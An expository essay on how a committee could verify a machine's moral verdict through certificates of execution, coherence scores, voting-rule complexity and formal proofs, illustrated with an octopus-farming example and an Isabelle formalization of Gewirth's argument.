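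Besides hunger, *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* raises other choices that such a specification would have to settle. One is whether to give the simulated thinker a body. Its author does his best thinking on walks or lying face down on a couch, so this choice could affect the conclusions. Another is whether to put the thinker through occasional events that test its convictions. Even a perfect model would only predict what the person would come to believe, which determines what is right only on views that define rightness by such a procedure.

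The committee could read and argue about a program of a few thousand lines, but not 1,000 brain models with billions of numbers each. A hash can show that the machine used the published file for citizen 417, but the committee would have to check in some other way whether that file resembles her, such as by comparing the model's answers with hers.

### Answers people gave and answers they would have given

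A procedure can also put questions to the citizens themselves. Each citizen could then use a secret key to digitally sign the question together with her answer, and anyone could check the signature with the matching public key. Changing either the question or the answer would make the signature invalid. The program can check all the signatures during the run, so that the certificate covers those checks too.

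This works because the answers are a fixed part of the input. Proofs of the kind described above require a computation with a complete mathematical definition, as *How to Avoid Debate* (Chen, Kalai and Xi, 2026) explains, so they generally fail when the computation can consult a person as a black box.

Even for recorded answers, a signature shows only that somebody with the key approved the message. A citizen may have misread the question, or somebody may have paid her to answer as she did. Idealized reflection is harder to certify because it depends on what she would have said if she had known more, and she can't have signed an answer she never gave.

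Suppose a citizen signs "license", while the model of her outputs "ban" after 300 simulated years. A certificate can establish that the model produced this output, but the citizen can't confirm that it represents her view, since she hasn't had the 300 years. She could sign a statement accepting whatever the model concludes, but that would authorize the model to decide for her without making it accurate.

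The models are easier to test over short stretches of reflection. The organizers could give some of the citizens a month of briefings on octopuses, collect their signed answers before and after, and see whether the models had predicted the changes. Good predictions would be some evidence that the models work over a month. No such comparison is available for conclusions at what Yudkowsky called long distance, which the citizens wouldn't understand.

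### Programs that nobody runs

In Christiano's formalization, the reflection process defines a goal but never runs, so there is no record for a prover to encode. *The formal goal is a pointer*, a forum post, answers the objection that nobody could compute such a goal. It argues that the designers only have to point to their values, because a self-improving AI will eventually have a very good model of them anyway.

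Even if this is a good way to give an AI a goal, the committee would receive only the AI's opinion of what the process would output. A SNARK could certify that the AI formed this opinion by running a specified program on specified data, but not that the opinion was true. To establish that, the committee would need a mathematical proof about the process itself, which nobody ran.

No general method can supply such proofs much faster than running the programs. This follows from the time hierarchy theorem, which goes back to work by Juris Hartmanis and Richard Stearns in 1965. In its usual form, the theorem is that for any reasonable functions t and T, if t(n) × log t(n) grows more slowly than T(n), then some problems can be solved in T(n) steps but not in t(n) steps.

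The proof is by contradiction. Suppose a predictor could take any program and any number T and determine, in only about √T steps, what the program answers within T steps. We could then write a program that runs the predictor on its own code and gives the opposite answer. For large T, this program would finish well within T steps, so the prediction would be wrong. So no such predictor can exist, however intelligent its designer. An honest prover has to find a verdict before it can certify it, so it can't have a fast method that works for every program either.

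The theorem limits how fast anyone can find the answers, but it doesn't determine how long the proofs must be. Every program of length n that stops within 2^n steps may have a certificate for its answer that a verifier can check in polynomial time. Nobody has ruled this out, but it would make NP equal to EXP, the class of problems a computer can solve in exponential time, and complexity theorists generally don't expect that. Even if such certificates exist, a prover might need about as long to find one as to run the program.

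The theorem also concerns all programs together, and a claim about a particular program can have a short proof. For example, a program could start at 0, add 1 a total of 2^(2^100) times and report whether the result is even. No computer will ever finish running it, but the answer is yes because 2^(2^100) is even. Nobody can count the primes below 2^(2^100) one by one either, but fewer than half of the numbers below it are prime, because 2 is the only even prime and odd numbers such as 1 and 9 aren't prime.

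Some claims about the octopus procedure might be just as easy to prove. If its last instruction can print only "ban", "license" or "leave alone", a reader of the code can prove that it never prints anything else. If the program only adds up the citizens' final rankings, and their discussion treats them all alike, it may be possible to prove that renumbering the citizens makes no difference. But to prove that it prints "ban", we'd have to show how centuries of argument between 1,000 detailed models would end. The proof might have to follow much of that argument, unless there were some reason why nearly every discussion reached the same conclusion.

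The AI might offer an estimate instead. *My plan for solving value loading is*, a forum discussion of AI goals, argues that exact predictions of very long deliberation may be infeasible, and that it is hard to specify what would count as a valid approximate one. If the AI reports that it is 90% confident in "ban", the committee has no calculation to check. The committee could compare the AI's forecasts with simulations short enough to run, but accurate forecasts of one simulated week may be poor evidence that its forecasts of the third century are accurate.

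### Tampering, skipped steps and altered inputs

A certificate of execution prevents several kinds of fraud. Suppose the machine's operator owns shares in an octopus farm. He could change "ban" to "license" after the run, but the proof would no longer match the output. He could stop after 50 of the 300 simulated years to save money, but he couldn't prove that the full program had finished. Or he could replace 100 of the models with ones that give animals' interests lower priority, but their hash would differ from the one he had published. For training, *zkLLMPoT* lists similar frauds that a sound proof excludes: using different weights from those the trainer committed to, changing the declared architecture or objective, and claiming a result that the model doesn't achieve.

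The operator has to publish the hashes of the program and the models before the run. Otherwise he could try many versions and certify only the one he liked. Random choices inside the program create the same opportunity. Suppose a random number sets the order in which the citizens hear the arguments, and one order in ten leads to "license". An operator who secretly tried twenty random numbers would have about an 88% chance of getting "license" at least once, and each run would have a valid certificate.

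A public lottery can prevent this if it draws the random number after the operator has published the hashes. The number is then an input like the others, and a certificate for a run with a different number fails the committee's check.

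## Certifying that a verdict is coherent or fairly aggregated

A certificate of execution can be valid even if the verdict contradicts itself or ignores a third of the citizens. To rule out such verdicts, the committee needs certificates of properties, which can exist only for properties with exact definitions. Philosophers and computer scientists have exact definitions for some kinds of coherence and for many ways of combining people's views fairly, and they know how hard several of these are to check.

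### Coherence as a sorting problem

Many philosophers think that moral views are justified by how well they fit together. John Rawls described a process in which people adjust their principles and their judgements about particular cases to each other until the two agree, and called the result reflective equilibrium. Thagard and Verbeurgt (1997), in *Coherence as Constraint Satisfaction*, turn this kind of fit into a mathematical problem. They start with a set of elements, which in ethics are principles and judgements. Some pairs of elements support each other and others conflict, and each of these pairs has a weight for the strength of the connection.

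The task is to divide the elements into accepted and rejected ones. A supporting pair is satisfied if both elements are accepted or both are rejected, and a conflicting pair is satisfied if one is accepted and the other rejected. The score W is the total weight of the satisfied pairs, and the most coherent division is the one with the highest W.

Suppose the citizens are left with five judgements about animals, J1 to J5, and each conflicts with the next around a ring, so that J5 conflicts with J1. Every conflict has a weight of 1. If the citizens accept J1 and J3 and reject the others, they satisfy every conflict except the one between J4 and J5, both of which they reject. Anyone can check this in a few seconds, so this division is a witness for the claim that the citizens can satisfy at least four of the five conflicts.

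No division can satisfy all five conflicts. As we go round the ring from J1, each satisfied conflict takes us from an accepted judgement to a rejected one or back again. To return to J1, we must switch an even number of times, and five is odd. The division that satisfies four conflicts and this parity argument together certify that four is the maximum, so nobody has to check all 32 divisions.

Thagard and Verbeurgt prove that finding the most coherent division is NP-hard in general, meaning at least as hard as every problem in NP. Their proof starts from MAX CUT, the known hard problem of splitting the points of a network into two groups so that as many links as possible run between the groups. If each point is a judgement and each link a conflict, the best split is also the most coherent division. A fast method for finding that division would therefore give a fast method for MAX CUT, and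 so for every problem in NP. Trying every division is infeasible even for 100 elements, which can be divided in about 1.3 × 10^30 ways.

The claim that some division reaches a certain score is in NP, because the division itself is a short proof. The claim that no division does better is in coNP, because one better division would refute it. If every true claim of this second kind had a short proof, NP and coNP would be the same class, and most complexity theorists think they aren't. The ring of five does have a short proof, since one fact about odd numbers applies to every division.

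Slightly more tangled conflicts need more thought. If four judgements all conflict with each other, there are six conflicts, and accepting any two judgements satisfies four of them. Any three of the judgements form a ring, so by the parity argument at least one conflict among them fails. There are four such rings, and each conflict belongs to only two of them, so at least two conflicts must fail overall. With hundreds of judgements, there may be no such argument of manageable length, and any that exists may be harder to find than the division was.

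### Bounds on the best score

The committee might settle for a division close to the maximum. Thagard and Verbeurgt adapt a method that Michel Goemans and David Williamson invented for MAX CUT, and prove that it achieves on average at least 87.8% of the highest possible score. If the best division satisfied 900 of 1,000 conflicts, the method would satisfy an average of at least 790. Johan Håstad proved that no efficient method can guarantee more than 16/17 of the maximum for MAX CUT, or about 94%, unless P equals NP.

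The Goemans–Williamson method also gives an upper bound for the committee's particular set of judgements. It represents each judgement by an arrow that may point in any direction, and scores a conflict between two judgements as (1 − cos θ)/2, where θ is the angle between their arrows. The score ranges from 0 for arrows pointing the same way to 1 for opposite arrows. An ordinary division is the special case in which every arrow points in one of two opposite directions, so no division can score higher than the best arrangement of arrows. A computer can efficiently find that arrangement to any accuracy the committee wants, along with a short proof that no arrangement is better.

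For the ring of five, the best arrangement turns by 144° from each judgement to the next. Each conflict then scores about 0.905, for a total of about 4.52. Since a division satisfies a whole number of conflicts, no division can satisfy more than four. For the four judgements that all conflict with each other, the bound is exactly 4. In larger networks, the bound is often higher than the best division's score. If the machine presents a division that scores 850 and a bound of 920, the committee knows that the division reaches at least 92% of the maximum, though a better one may exist.

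The machine would also have to specify how it measures the degree of coherence. Thagard and Verbeurgt would ideally use the ratio of W to the score of the best division, but that score is usually unknown, so they suggest using the ratio of W to the total weight of all the constraints instead. The best divisions of the ring get 100% on the ideal measure and 80% on the alternative. A low figure on the alternative could mean either that the machine searched badly or that these judgements can't be reconciled any better.

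### An equilibrium can have rivals

The committee can't tell from a high score which judgements to accept. In the ring of five, ten divisions satisfy four conflicts, because any one of the five conflicts can fail, and in each case J1 can be accepted or rejected. If J1 is the judgement that octopus farming ought to be banned, five of the ten best divisions accept it and five reject it. Even if the machine certified that its division is as coherent as possible, that would give the committee no reason to prefer a ban.

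In any network, not only a ring, each division has a mirror image with the same score, because swapping the two sides doesn't change which pairs are together and which are apart. A modeller can break the tie by giving priority to some judgements, such as the ones people feel most sure about, but somebody then has to defend that choice on grounds other than the coherence score.

The committee could also quickly check a weaker property, that no single change would improve the division. One method Thagard and Verbeurgt describe starts from a random division and repeatedly moves whichever element raises the score most, until no move helps. To check the result, the committee only has to try moving each element once. But the result may be far from the best. Suppose six judgements form a ring in which each conflicts with its two neighbours, and the method stops after accepting the first, third,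 fourth and sixth. This satisfies four conflicts and no single move satisfies more, yet accepting only the first, third and fifth would satisfy all six.

Thagard and Verbeurgt mostly use a neural network, in which connected units raise or lower each other's activity until they settle. The network isn't guaranteed to find the most coherent division, though in their tests it gave the same results as the Goemans–Williamson method except in how it handled ties. All the networks settled within 200 rounds, including some with more than 150 propositions. Wright, in *The Incoherence of Heuristically Explaining Coherence*, criticizes the use of this model to explain how people think. If people rely on shortcuts that can miss the most coherent division, then finding the most coherent division isn't quite what they do. A certificate would have to make the same distinction, because showing that the procedure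 settled on a division is much weaker than showing that no other division is more coherent.

Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun stay closer to Rawls in *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021). In their formal model, a person has a set of commitments and a theory, and the score rewards three things:

- how well the theory accounts for the commitments;
- how systematic the theory is, meaning how much follows from few principles;
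- how close the commitments stay to the ones the person started with.

The person picks the best theory for the current commitments, then the best commitments for that theory, and repeats these steps until nothing changes. Beisbart and his colleagues distinguish this process from its target, a pair of theory and commitments with the highest overall score, because the process can stop at a pair with a lower score.

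To certify the target, the machine would have to show that no other pair scores higher. With seven sentences, each of which a person can accept, reject or leave open, there are 3^7 = 2,187 possible sets of commitments and at most as many theories, so a computer can check every pair, of which there are fewer than five million. With thirty sentences, there are up to about 4 × 10^28 pairs.

There may also be more than one equilibrium. In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel used the model to simulate whether people who start with different views reach the same position. They generally didn't, although the process did increase their agreement. He concludes that reflective equilibrium can justify more than one position, but not just any position. So even if the octopus committee had a certified equilibrium containing "ban", an equally good one might contain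 "license". To rule this out, the machine would have to show that every equilibrium contains "ban", and a single equilibrium without it would refute that claim.

### Combining the citizens' rankings

If the citizens still disagree after reflecting, the procedure has to combine their views. Suppose each citizen ranks the three options. A Condorcet winner is an option that beats each of the others in a head-to-head majority vote. If there were twenty options instead, the committee could confirm a Condorcet winner without the prover's help by counting the ballots for nineteen comparisons.

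There may be no such winner, however. Suppose the rankings are these:

| Citizens | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 400 | ban | license | leave alone |
| 350 | license | leave alone | ban |
| 250 | leave alone | ban | license |

Then 650 citizens prefer banning to licensing, 750 prefer licensing to leaving the farms alone, and 600 prefer leaving them alone to banning. The majority preferences form a cycle, even though no individual citizen's preferences do.

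John Kemeny's method picks the ranking with the fewest disagreements, counting one each time a citizen ranks a pair of options the other way round. The ranking "ban, license, leave alone" has 350 + 250 + 600 = 1,200 disagreements. The machine can prove that this is the minimum without listing the other five rankings. A ranking that followed all three majorities would still go against the minorities of 350, 250 and 400 citizens, which makes 1,000 disagreements. But the majorities form a cycle, so every ranking must overrule at least one of them. Overruling the majority of 600 to 400 adds the fewest disagreements, 200, so no ranking can have fewer than 1,200.

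The short proof works because, as with the ring of judgements, one circle accounts for the whole shortfall. John Bartholdi, Craig Tovey and Michael Trick proved in 1989 that finding the best Kemeny ranking is NP-hard when the number of options can grow. They proved the same for Charles Dodgson's (Lewis Carroll's) method, which picks the option that needs the fewest swaps of neighbouring options on the ballots to become a Condorcet winner.

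In the example, banning needs 101 swaps, because 400 citizens prefer it to leaving the farms alone and a majority is 501. Licensing needs 151 swaps and leaving the farms alone needs 251. A list of the 101 swaps certifies that banning can win with that many. To certify that banning is the Dodgson winner, the machine also has to show that no rival can win with fewer. This is easy with three options, but with many, moving an option up a ballot may take it past several rivals, and the best combination of moves can be very hard to find.

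In 1997, Edith Hemaspaandra, Lane Hemaspaandra and Jörg Rothe showed that deciding whether an option is the Dodgson winner is exactly as hard as the hardest problems a polynomial-time computer could solve by asking many NP questions at once. An analogous result holds for Kemeny. Because those questions can have "no" as well as "yes" answers, short certificates for every Dodgson or Kemeny winner would again make NP and coNP the same class.

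A parliamentary committee with three options can ignore all this. It becomes relevant if the machine has to rank many detailed bills.

### Deriving an outcome from axioms

Even when the count is correct, the committee may wonder why it should accept the voting rule. *Automated Justification of Collective Decisions via Constraint Solving* (Arthur Boixel and Ulle Endriss, 2020) defines a certificate called a justification, which is based on axioms. Axioms are general requirements on voting rules, such as treating all citizens equally. A justification consists of axioms that the committee accepts and a list of their applications to particular sets of ballots, which together force the outcome. At least one voting rule must satisfy all of these axioms, because contradictory axioms could justify any outcome.

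Suppose 600 citizens rank the options "ban, license, leave alone" and 400 rank them "license, leave alone, ban". One possible axiom is that a Condorcet winner must win. Since 600 of the 1,000 citizens prefer banning to each alternative, this axiom justifies "ban" in a single step.

The committee could also start from these four axioms:

- Cancellation: if every head-to-head comparison is a tie, all the options tie.
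- Symmetry: if exchanging the names of some options leaves the ballot counts unchanged, those options win or lose together.
- Efficiency: an option can't win if everyone prefers the same other option to it.
- Reinforcement: if some options win in each of several separate groups, exactly those options win when the groups vote together.

These justify "license":

1. Imagine 800 more citizens, of whom 400 rank the options "leave alone, ban, license" and 400 the reverse. By cancellation, all three options tie among them. By reinforcement, adding them to the real citizens doesn't change who wins.
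2. Now divide the 1,800 citizens differently. Put 1,200 of them in a group with 400 ballots each for "ban, license, leave alone", "license, leave alone, ban" and "leave alone, ban, license". By symmetry, all three options tie in this group.
3. Put another 400 in a group with 200 ballots for "ban, license, leave alone" and 200 for "license, ban, leave alone". Efficiency excludes leaving the farms alone, and by symmetry the other two tie.
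4. The last 200 all rank the options "license, ban, leave alone", so by efficiency licensing wins among them.
5. Licensing is the only option that wins in all three groups. By reinforcement it wins among the 1,800, and therefore also among the original 1,000.

The Borda count satisfies all four axioms. Here it gives two points for a first place and one for a second, so licensing gets 1,400 points, banning 1,200 and leaving the farms alone 400.

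Both justifications are correct. They reach opposite verdicts from the same ballots because no voting rule can satisfy all five axioms, as the example proves. The committee can check every step of either justification in a few minutes, but it still has to decide whether it cares more about majorities or reinforcement.

Such justifications might still be useless if they ran to millions of steps. In *Explainable Voting* (2020), Dominik Peters, Ariel Procaccia, Alexandros Psomas and Zixin Zhou proved that every outcome of the Borda count has an explanation whose length grows at most like m², where m is the number of options, however many citizens vote. They also proved that some outcomes need explanations of about that length. For twenty options, m² is 400, so a committee with a few weeks could probably read the whole explanation.

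Kemeny's and Dodgson's methods can't have a comparable guarantee unless NP equals coNP, because explanations of polynomial length with easily checked steps would be short certificates for their outcomes. A committee that wants to verify outcomes therefore has some reason to prefer the Borda count, although Kemeny's and Dodgson's methods, unlike the Borda count, always choose a Condorcet winner when there is one.

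### A fairness condition that is easier to check

Researchers have also changed a fairness condition to make it easier to check. Suppose the 1,000 citizens have to choose 10 animal-welfare measures from a list of 60, and each citizen approves as many as she likes. If the 10 most popular measures went through, a bare majority with identical tastes could choose all of them. A proportional package would give 100 like-minded citizens some claim to one measure, and 200 some claim to two.

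Haris Aziz and colleagues made this idea precise in a 2017 paper on electing committees, which is mathematically the same problem. Their condition, extended justified representation (EJR), applies to every group of at least 100 × ℓ citizens who all approve the same ℓ measures, where ℓ is a whole number from 1 to 10. It requires that at least one member of each such group approves ℓ or more of the measures in the package.

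A critic can easily demonstrate a violation by naming the group and the measures its members agree on. But Aziz and colleagues proved that checking whether a package satisfies EJR is coNP-complete, so we can't expect every package that satisfies it to have a short certificate. Checking directly would mean going through the possible sets of shared measures. With 60 measures there are about 93 billion sets of up to ten, which a computer could still manage. With 200 measures and a package of 30, there are more than 10^35 sets.

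In *Robust and Verifiable Proportionality Axioms for Multiwinner Voting* (2023), Markus Brill and Jannik Peters propose a stronger condition, EJR+. It applies whenever a group of 100 × ℓ citizens all approve one measure that the package leaves out, whereas the earlier condition required them to agree on ℓ measures. At least one member of the group must then approve ℓ or more of the measures in the package.

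For example, suppose 200 citizens all want a ban on live transport, but the package leaves it out, and each of them approves only one measure in the package. If no 200 citizens agree on two measures, this doesn't violate EJR, but it still violates EJR+, because these citizens are a fifth of the total, they all want the same missing measure, and none of them has two approved measures in the package.

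EJR+ is much easier to check. For each of the 50 measures left out and each ℓ from 1 to 10, the committee counts the citizens who approve that measure but fewer than ℓ of the measures in the package. The package fails if any count reaches 100 × ℓ. The test takes 500 counts, which a clerk could do with a spreadsheet.

Any package that satisfies EJR+ also satisfies EJR. If a package violates EJR for some group, it must leave out at least one of the ℓ measures the whole group approves, since otherwise every member would approve ℓ measures in it. The package then also violates EJR+ for that group. So when a package passes the 500 counts, the committee has also certified that it satisfies EJR, which is hard to check in general. Packages that satisfy EJR but not EJR+ remain hard to certify.

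Brill and Peters show that some package always satisfies EJR+ and that known voting methods find one efficiently, so the committee loses little by requiring EJR+. Other ideals may have no stronger version that is both easy to check and always possible to meet. A committee that insisted on checkable conditions might then have to accept a weaker one, and would need to ask whether it still protects what the committee cares about.

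### Finding and checking in Stenseke's analysis

Stenseke (2024), in *On the computational complexity of ethics*, asks how hard it would be for a machine to follow the main types of moral theory: consequentialism, which judges acts by their outcomes; deontology, which judges them by rules and duties; and virtue ethics, which concerns character and, for a machine, is largely a matter of learning. Most of the problems these theories pose are intractable, and he concludes that perfect moral machines are impossible if P ≠ NP. His results mainly concern finding answers, which can be much harder than checking them.

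For consequentialism, he starts with a machine that can query an oracle for the value of any plan. With n possible actions and plans of any size, finding the best plan takes about 2^n queries, because two good actions may be terrible together. If order matters as well, even four actions make 64 plans. The machine can prove with a single query that a plan is worth at least a certain amount. To prove that the plan is the best, it would have to query all the others, since any of them might be better. Checking that a plan is optimal is therefore as hard as finding it, unless the machine has some information about how the values arise.

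A machine without an oracle has to predict what its actions will cause. Computing exact probabilities in a general causal network requires a kind of counting that is probably harder than any problem in NP, but the sum-check protocol can verify such counts if the prover is powerful enough to compute them. Planning over a finite period with incomplete information is PSPACE-complete, so it is unlikely to have short witnesses. But Adi Shamir extended sum-check to show that every problem in PSPACE has an interactive proof, in which the verifier asks the prover partly random questions.

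Some deontological rules are easy both to follow and to check. Stenseke considers a version of the Golden Rule under which an act is permissible if it is acceptable given the preferences of everyone else. With 50 possible acts, 1,000 people and 20 preferences each, a machine that knows how each act affects each preference has to make a million comparisons. The committee's own computers could repeat these in an instant. It is harder to find out how each act affects each preference, and no complexity result addresses that difficulty.

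Rules that depend on how other people will behave are harder. In a Nash equilibrium, no one can do better by changing only their own behaviour. Stenseke reports that finding one is PPAD-complete even for two players, so no efficient method is known or expected, although an equilibrium always exists. Checking one is easy in a two-player game, because the committee only has to see whether either player could gain by switching. But a game can have more than one equilibrium, as when drivers could all keep left or all keep right. Deciding whether some equilibrium gives the players a total payoff of at least K is NP-complete. An equilibrium with that payoff is a witness that one exists, but the claim that there is no such equilibrium is in coNP.

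Stenseke lists validity in S5, a logic of necessity and possibility, as NP-complete. But Richard Ladner showed in 1977 that satisfiability in S5 is NP-complete, which makes validity coNP-complete. A formula is satisfiable if it is true in at least one possible situation, and that situation can serve as a witness. Validity requires the formula to be true in every possible situation, so there is generally no short witness for it. The two problems are about equally hard to solve, so the distinction can get lost when the main concern is how hard the answer is to find.

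The table sets some of Stenseke's results on finding answers beside what is known about checking them.

| Problem | Finding an answer | Checking a proposed answer |
|---|---|---|
| Best plan from n actions, with an oracle | about 2^n questions | "worth at least v" takes one question; "the best" takes about 2^n |
| Finite planning with incomplete information | PSPACE-complete | possible with an interactive proof |
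| Golden Rule with known preferences | easy | easy |
| Nash equilibrium for two players | PPAD-complete | easy |
| Nash equilibrium with the highest total payoff | NP-hard | "at least K" is easy; "the highest" probably has no short certificate |

A machine that follows virtue ethics might have to learn from labelled examples which acts are courageous. Stenseke gives a standard formula for how many examples are enough, (1/ε) × ln(H/δ), where H is the number of candidate rules, ε is the highest acceptable error rate and δ is the probability of learning a rule that exceeds it. With a million candidate rules, an error rate of 5% and a 1% chance of failure, about 370 examples are enough, assuming that one of the candidate rules is exactly right. Finding a rule that fits the examples can still be NP-hard.

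Testing the finished rule is easier. The committee could try it on 90 random new cases. If the rule's error rate is above 5%, it has less than a 1% chance of getting them all right, no matter how many rules the machine searched through or how it selected this one. The test is reliable only if future cases resemble these 90 and whoever labelled them can recognize courage.

Stenseke also proposes that a moral theory meant to guide action should pose only problems that its followers can solve with the time, memory and knowledge they have. A committee bound by a machine's verdicts could instead ask for a theory whose answers it can check. The Golden Rule with known preferences would meet both standards. A theory that required two players to reach some Nash equilibrium might be too hard for them to follow unaided, but they could check an equilibrium that a machine found. A theory that required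 the best of all possible plans would generally meet neither standard.

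## Moral arguments written as formal proofs

A machine can also support its verdict with an argument. Suppose it gives the committee this one:

1. The law ought to ban any practice that causes severe suffering for a minor benefit.
2. Octopus farming causes severe suffering for a minor benefit.
3. Therefore, the law ought to ban octopus farming.

If the argument is valid, the committee only has to decide whether it accepts the premises. If an argument has hundreds of steps, a mistake in any of them could go unnoticed, but a computer can check every step if somebody writes the argument as a formal proof.

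### How a proof assistant works

A proof assistant, such as Isabelle/HOL or Lean, is a program for writing and checking formal proofs. The user declares the basic terms, states the premises as axioms in a formal language, and derives the conclusion from them. The octopus argument takes two steps. The first applies premise 1 to octopus farming, which gives "if octopus farming causes severe suffering for a minor benefit, the law ought to ban it". The second combines this with premise 2.

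A small program called the kernel checks the proof. It contains a fixed list of rules and accepts a statement as a theorem only if the rules produce it from axioms and earlier theorems. Other programs can search for the steps, and nobody has to trust them because the kernel checks what they find. Checking time is roughly proportional to the length of the full derivation.

Isabelle also comes with Sledgehammer, which looks for proofs, and Nitpick, which looks for models. A model is a small imaginary situation in which all the given statements are true, so finding one for the axioms shows that they are consistent. Consistency matters because, as with the voting axioms, contradictory premises could justify any verdict.

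### Gewirth's argument in Isabelle

The American philosopher Alan Gewirth tried to derive a moral principle from what people commit themselves to when they act. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Alan Gewirth (1912-2004)*, he starts from the claim that anyone who acts regards her purpose as good. She can't achieve her purposes without freedom and well-being, so she must regard these as necessary goods. She must then hold that other people ought not to interfere with them, which amounts to claiming a right to them. She claims this right only because she is an agent, so she must accept that every agent has it. Gewirth called this rule the Principle of Generic Consistency. It requires people to respect their own freedom and well-being and that of the people their actions affect.

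Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote the argument in Isabelle/HOL, and they added a stronger version of the theorem in 2019. They used a logic that can express conditional obligations and sentences with "I", whose truth depends on the speaker. They defined a right to something as an obligation that nobody interfere with one's having it. In plain words, their proof runs roughly like this:

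1. I need freedom and well-being for any purpose.
2. Whatever I need for a good purpose is good for me, so freedom and well-being are good for me.
3. If something is possible, it ought to be so on condition that it is necessarily good for me. So I ought to have freedom and well-being.
4. What ought to be so also ought to be possible. So it ought to be possible for me to have them.
5. Something is possible exactly when nobody interferes with it. So it ought to be that nobody interferes with my freedom and well-being.
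6. By definition, I therefore have a right to them. The proof doesn't depend on who "I" am, so the same holds for every agent.

*Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (Fuenmayor and Benzmüller, 2019) reports that a laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. The program Nitpick found a model of the axioms with one individual and two possible situations, so the axioms are consistent.

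Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add the general premises in steps 3, 4 and 5 to fill gaps in the argument. They also added a premise that being an agent is an essential property of every agent. The premise in step 4 amends the principle that "ought" implies "can", and they think the new version is closer to Gewirth's text. They call the issues they fixed minor and say they want to demonstrate a method, not defend Gewirth.

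### What the check didn't catch

The premise about interference is an equivalence. If an avalanche has buried a hiker and she can no longer have freedom or well-being, the premise implies that somebody is interfering with her, which isn't what "interfere" normally means. The proof relies on this equivalence to move from what ought to be possible for me to what other people ought not to do.

The premise in step 3 has a more serious problem, which readers will find only by working through the published definitions. In this logic, "A ought to be so, given B" can be true only if A and B can be true together. So the premise implies that anything possible is necessarily good for me in at least one situation. But under the formalization's definition, whatever is necessarily good in one situation is necessarily good in all of them. Everything possible is therefore necessarily good for everybody.

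That includes a life without freedom and well-being, which is possible according to another axiom. By the same reasoning as in step 3, each of us ought both to have freedom and well-being and to lack them. Nitpick still finds a model because the logic allows conflicting obligations.

The proof script in *Theory GewirthArgument* depends on this side effect. It goes from the claim that I need freedom and well-being to the claim that I have a right to them without using the assumption that I act on a purpose. The axioms therefore give the right to every individual, agent or not. For example, one could use them to prove that an octopus has a right to its freedom, and then that it ought not to be free.

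Fuenmayor and Benzmüller describe the premise as the weakest they had found that completes the proof, so they presumably didn't intend any of this. A different version might avoid the problem. But the kernel reported no error, since every step follows from the axioms.

### What critics of Gewirth reject

The added premises are close to the step in Gewirth's argument that philosophers dispute most, from "I need this" to "other people ought not to take it". A chess player needs her queen and wants her opponent to leave it alone, but she doesn't think he does wrong by taking it. Alasdair MacIntyre objected in *After Virtue* (1981) that needing something is quite different from having a right to it, and that rights depend on socially established rules.

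Gewirth answers that an agent who denies having the right accepts that others may leave her without freedom and well-being, although she must have them as an agent. A critic can reply that somebody who recognizes no duties needn't judge what others may do to her.

*Gewirthian Prudence, Generic Agency, and Moral Rights* (Bauhn, 2024) defends Gewirth but identifies another critical step in his argument, the move from particular people with particular goals to an agent in general. Bernard Williams objected that nobody can be a rational agent "and no more", and Virginia Held that the theory concerns ideal agents, not real ones. Bauhn replies that prudent people don't know what purposes they will have later, so they have reason to protect what they would need for any purpose.

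Another objection, from Christine Korsgaard, is that the argument treats reasons as private, so my reason to protect my freedom need not be a reason for you. Beyleveld calls this a misreading in *Korsgaard v Gewirth on Universalisation*. But in *The principle of generic consistency as the supreme principle of human rights* (2012), he acknowledges that philosophers have met Gewirth's claim with "widespread scepticism".

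All of these critics can accept that the Isabelle proof is valid and still reject one of its axioms. Even if the whole argument is accepted, it does not quite establish the principle itself. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Gewirth's argument strictly shows that rational agents must hold that all agents have these rights, not that all agents actually have them.

### Theorems about principles that conflict

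A different kind of theorem doesn't require the committee to accept any moral premise. An example comes from Derek Parfit's work on population ethics, which concerns how to compare outcomes with different numbers of people. Suppose population A has 1,000 people, each with a well-being of 100. A+ has the same people plus another 1,000 at 50, whose lives are still worth living. B has 2,000 people at 80. Three claims seem plausible:

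- A+ is at least as good as A, because adding lives worth living doesn't make things worse.
- B is better than A+, because it is more equal and its average is 80 instead of 75.
- A is better than B. Otherwise, by repeating the step from A to B, we would have to prefer a vast population whose lives are barely worth living.

"At least as good as" is transitive if, whenever X is at least as good as Y and Y is at least as good as Z, X is at least as good as Z. Given transitivity, the first two claims imply that B is better than A, which contradicts the third. Parent and Benzmüller (2023), in *Conditional normative reasoning as a fragment of HOL*, encoded the claims in Isabelle, where Sledgehammer confirmed the contradiction. When they dropped transitivity, Nitpick found a model with three possible worlds that satisfies all the claims.

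They then used the tools to test weaker replacements for transitivity. One forbids only cycles in which each outcome is strictly better than the next, and it avoids the contradiction. Another allows for differences too small to notice, but it still leads to the contradiction.

The result also depends on what "best" means. It could mean "at least as good as every alternative" or "not worse than any alternative", and these differ when some outcomes can't be compared. Transitivity alone produces the contradiction on the first reading, but on the second it does so only if there are finitely many possible worlds. Sledgehammer confirmed this for up to seven worlds, and Parent and Benzmüller proved the general result by hand. Two careful translators could therefore get different theorems from the same English sentences.

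Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem is the best-known result of this kind. It concerns rules that turn any set of individual rankings of three or more options into a collective ranking. No such rule can follow every unanimous preference, compare each pair of options only by how people rank that pair, and avoid making one person a dictator.

Published proofs of Arrow's impossibility theorem have contained mistakes and gaps. Blau found minor mistakes in Arrow's original proofs, according to *A Reexamination of Proof Approaches for the Impossibility Theorem* (2023). *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) reports that when Tobias Nipkow translated later proofs into Isabelle, one statement needed an extra 20-line proof, and another proof left out material he needed to formalize it.

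A committee that trusts the translation learns only that it must give up at least one of the principles, as with the five voting axioms. We can read any valid argument the same way, because its premises can't all be true if its conclusion is false. The Isabelle proof shows that nobody can consistently accept all of its axioms and deny that agents have a right to freedom and well-being.

### Rejecting a premise because of the conclusion

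A committee member who is sure that octopus farming is permissible can therefore accept that the opening argument is valid and infer that one of its premises is false. This can be reasonable. Many philosophers, for example, reject the view that the outcome with the most total well-being is best, because it implies that a vast population with lives barely worth living would be better than ten billion very happy people.

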